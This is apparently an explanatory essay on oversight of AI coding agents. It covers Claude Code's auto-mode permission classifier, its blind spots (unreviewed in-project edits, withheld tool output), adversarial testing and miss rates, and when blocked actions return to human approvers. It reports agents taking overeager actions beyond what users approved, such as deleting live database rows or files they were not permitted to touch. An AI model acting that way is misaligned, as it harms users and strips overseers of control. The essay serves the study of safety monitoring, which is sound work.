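Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train people to recognise their own fatigue, have them practise regularly without AI, make breaks compulsory and rotate them between tasks. Practice without AI should preserve the skill of reading commands. A new approver is less habituated but knows less about the task, so rotating approvers halfway through a session may replace a tired developer with someone in the same position as the colleague on call. Changing approvers between one task and the next would avoid this.

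Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see how often people catch them. Unlike the study of 1,053 testers, this would measure the catch rate in ordinary work, where people care about the result. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. An explanation could persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and tool output might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also did worse when it received this material on overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve.

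At step 11 the classifier would have more information than a person who sees only the prompt. It would have the developer's request to reset the test database and the earlier command that copied a settings file from another folder. It would not have the copied file's contents, so it might not detect that the file includes the name `billing-live`.

The classifier also doesn't review calls to tools that only read or search, or edits to files inside the project. Anthropic considers these edits easy to review and reverse later, but an edit can make a later command dangerous.

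Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about what a command will affect. It is told which unsaved code changes exist before a command that could discard them, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code. Giving it the name of the database before a reset would be a similar addition. There is some evidence that such context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. Among attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

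### The production record

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

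This comparison is observational, since nobody randomly assigned sessions to a mode. People may have chosen manual approval because they were working on riskier systems, where serious harm is more likely whoever does the approving. The groups could also have differed in experience or session length.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and six of them caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out. The record is consistent with auto mode being safer, and the test in which the classifier and the testers faced the same commands is stronger evidence of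 that.

### Ambiguous requests

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on 128 requests. The two tests covered different kinds of action. Anthropic used actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made the goal clear but deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch or how much damage it might do.

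Part of the 81% reflects file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviewed and which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests it did no better than blocking at random.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the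 request nor in any tool's output. Both a checker and a colleague answering on his phone could only guess at such rules.

Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve this. Codex missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

Adding one sentence to the request, specifying which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, helped much more. Yang and colleagues then had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

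| Checker | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed with the limits stated | Allowed actions blocked, original request | Blocked with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had become better at telling the actions apart, not just more cautious. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

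Stating the limits is not always enough. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, so the checker also has to know whose job it is. In a procedure that Yang and colleagues tried with several models, the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they were given only the limits, and 4% when they could also see the output of earlier tools. The developer at step 11 has the same problem. Her request already limits the reset to the test database, but she still has to find out which database the command will reset.

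These results suggest that it is a better use of a person's time to say once, before the work begins, what the agent may touch than to approve ambiguous actions one by one. The person who starts the task usually knows these limits. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice than in the table, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so none were missing or wrong. People may not think of every limit, and in Yan's study those who wrote rules in advance mostly told the assistant to ask them first.

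### When the prompts come back

Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions. But if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. A busy user therefore has an extra reason to approve the action, because doing so also ends the interruptions.

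The person asked to approve an action may not have seen any of the agent's work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. When a prompt arrives from one of them, he first has to recall what that session was for.

The gap in the approver's knowledge will grow as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. An agent may finish a 27-hour task much faster, but someone who first looks near the end has still missed the equivalent of more than three working days of decisions. This is an extreme form of the automation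 conundrum.

The two triggers probably indicate different things. In Anthropic's early test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 5,000 harmless calls would reach 20 blocks without any dangerous action. The chance of three independent false blocks in a row is only about 1 in 16 million (0.004³), so a run of three usually means that the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks. But the classifier may also wrongly block three versions of the same harmless command for the same reason.

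A returned prompt is much more likely to involve a harmful call than an ordinary prompt is. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tool calls are harmful. If the classifier blocks 83% of the harmful calls and 0.4% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 8 harmful calls and 40 harmless ones. About one in six blocked calls is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 calls overall.

Under the penalties assumed earlier for the database reset (100 units for approving a harmful action and 5 for refusing a harmless one), the average penalty is about 17 units for approving a typical blocked call and about 4 for refusing it. Someone who knows nothing about the task should therefore refuse, whereas approving everything was the better policy for the original reset prompts. This depends on how rare harmful calls are. If only 1 in 10,000 calls were harmful, about 2% of blocked calls would be, and approving would again have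 the lower average penalty.

Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, and at Gusto, a payroll company, only about 10% of auto mode sessions include a block. For plainly dangerous commands, the reduction in prompts seems worth the loss of awareness, because the classifier catches far more of them than people do. But when a blocked action comes back to a person, they can only uphold or overturn the block. If they approve a harmful action because they don't know the task, they remove the classifier's protection.

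The trade is less favourable for state-dependent harm. The classifier may allow the reset at step 11 because it lacks information about which database the settings specify, and then no prompt appears. If it blocks the reset, the developer may overturn the block because she remembers asking for a reset. In both cases someone or something has to check the target database, and reducing the number of prompts does not provide that check.

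Returned prompts could reasonably include more detail than ordinary ones because there are few of them and each is more likely to matter. Claude Code already keeps a list of recent denials that users can open. A returned prompt could show the blocked actions and the classifier's reasons alongside the target and the user's request. Answering "Yes" could allow only the action awaiting approval, without turning auto mode back on.
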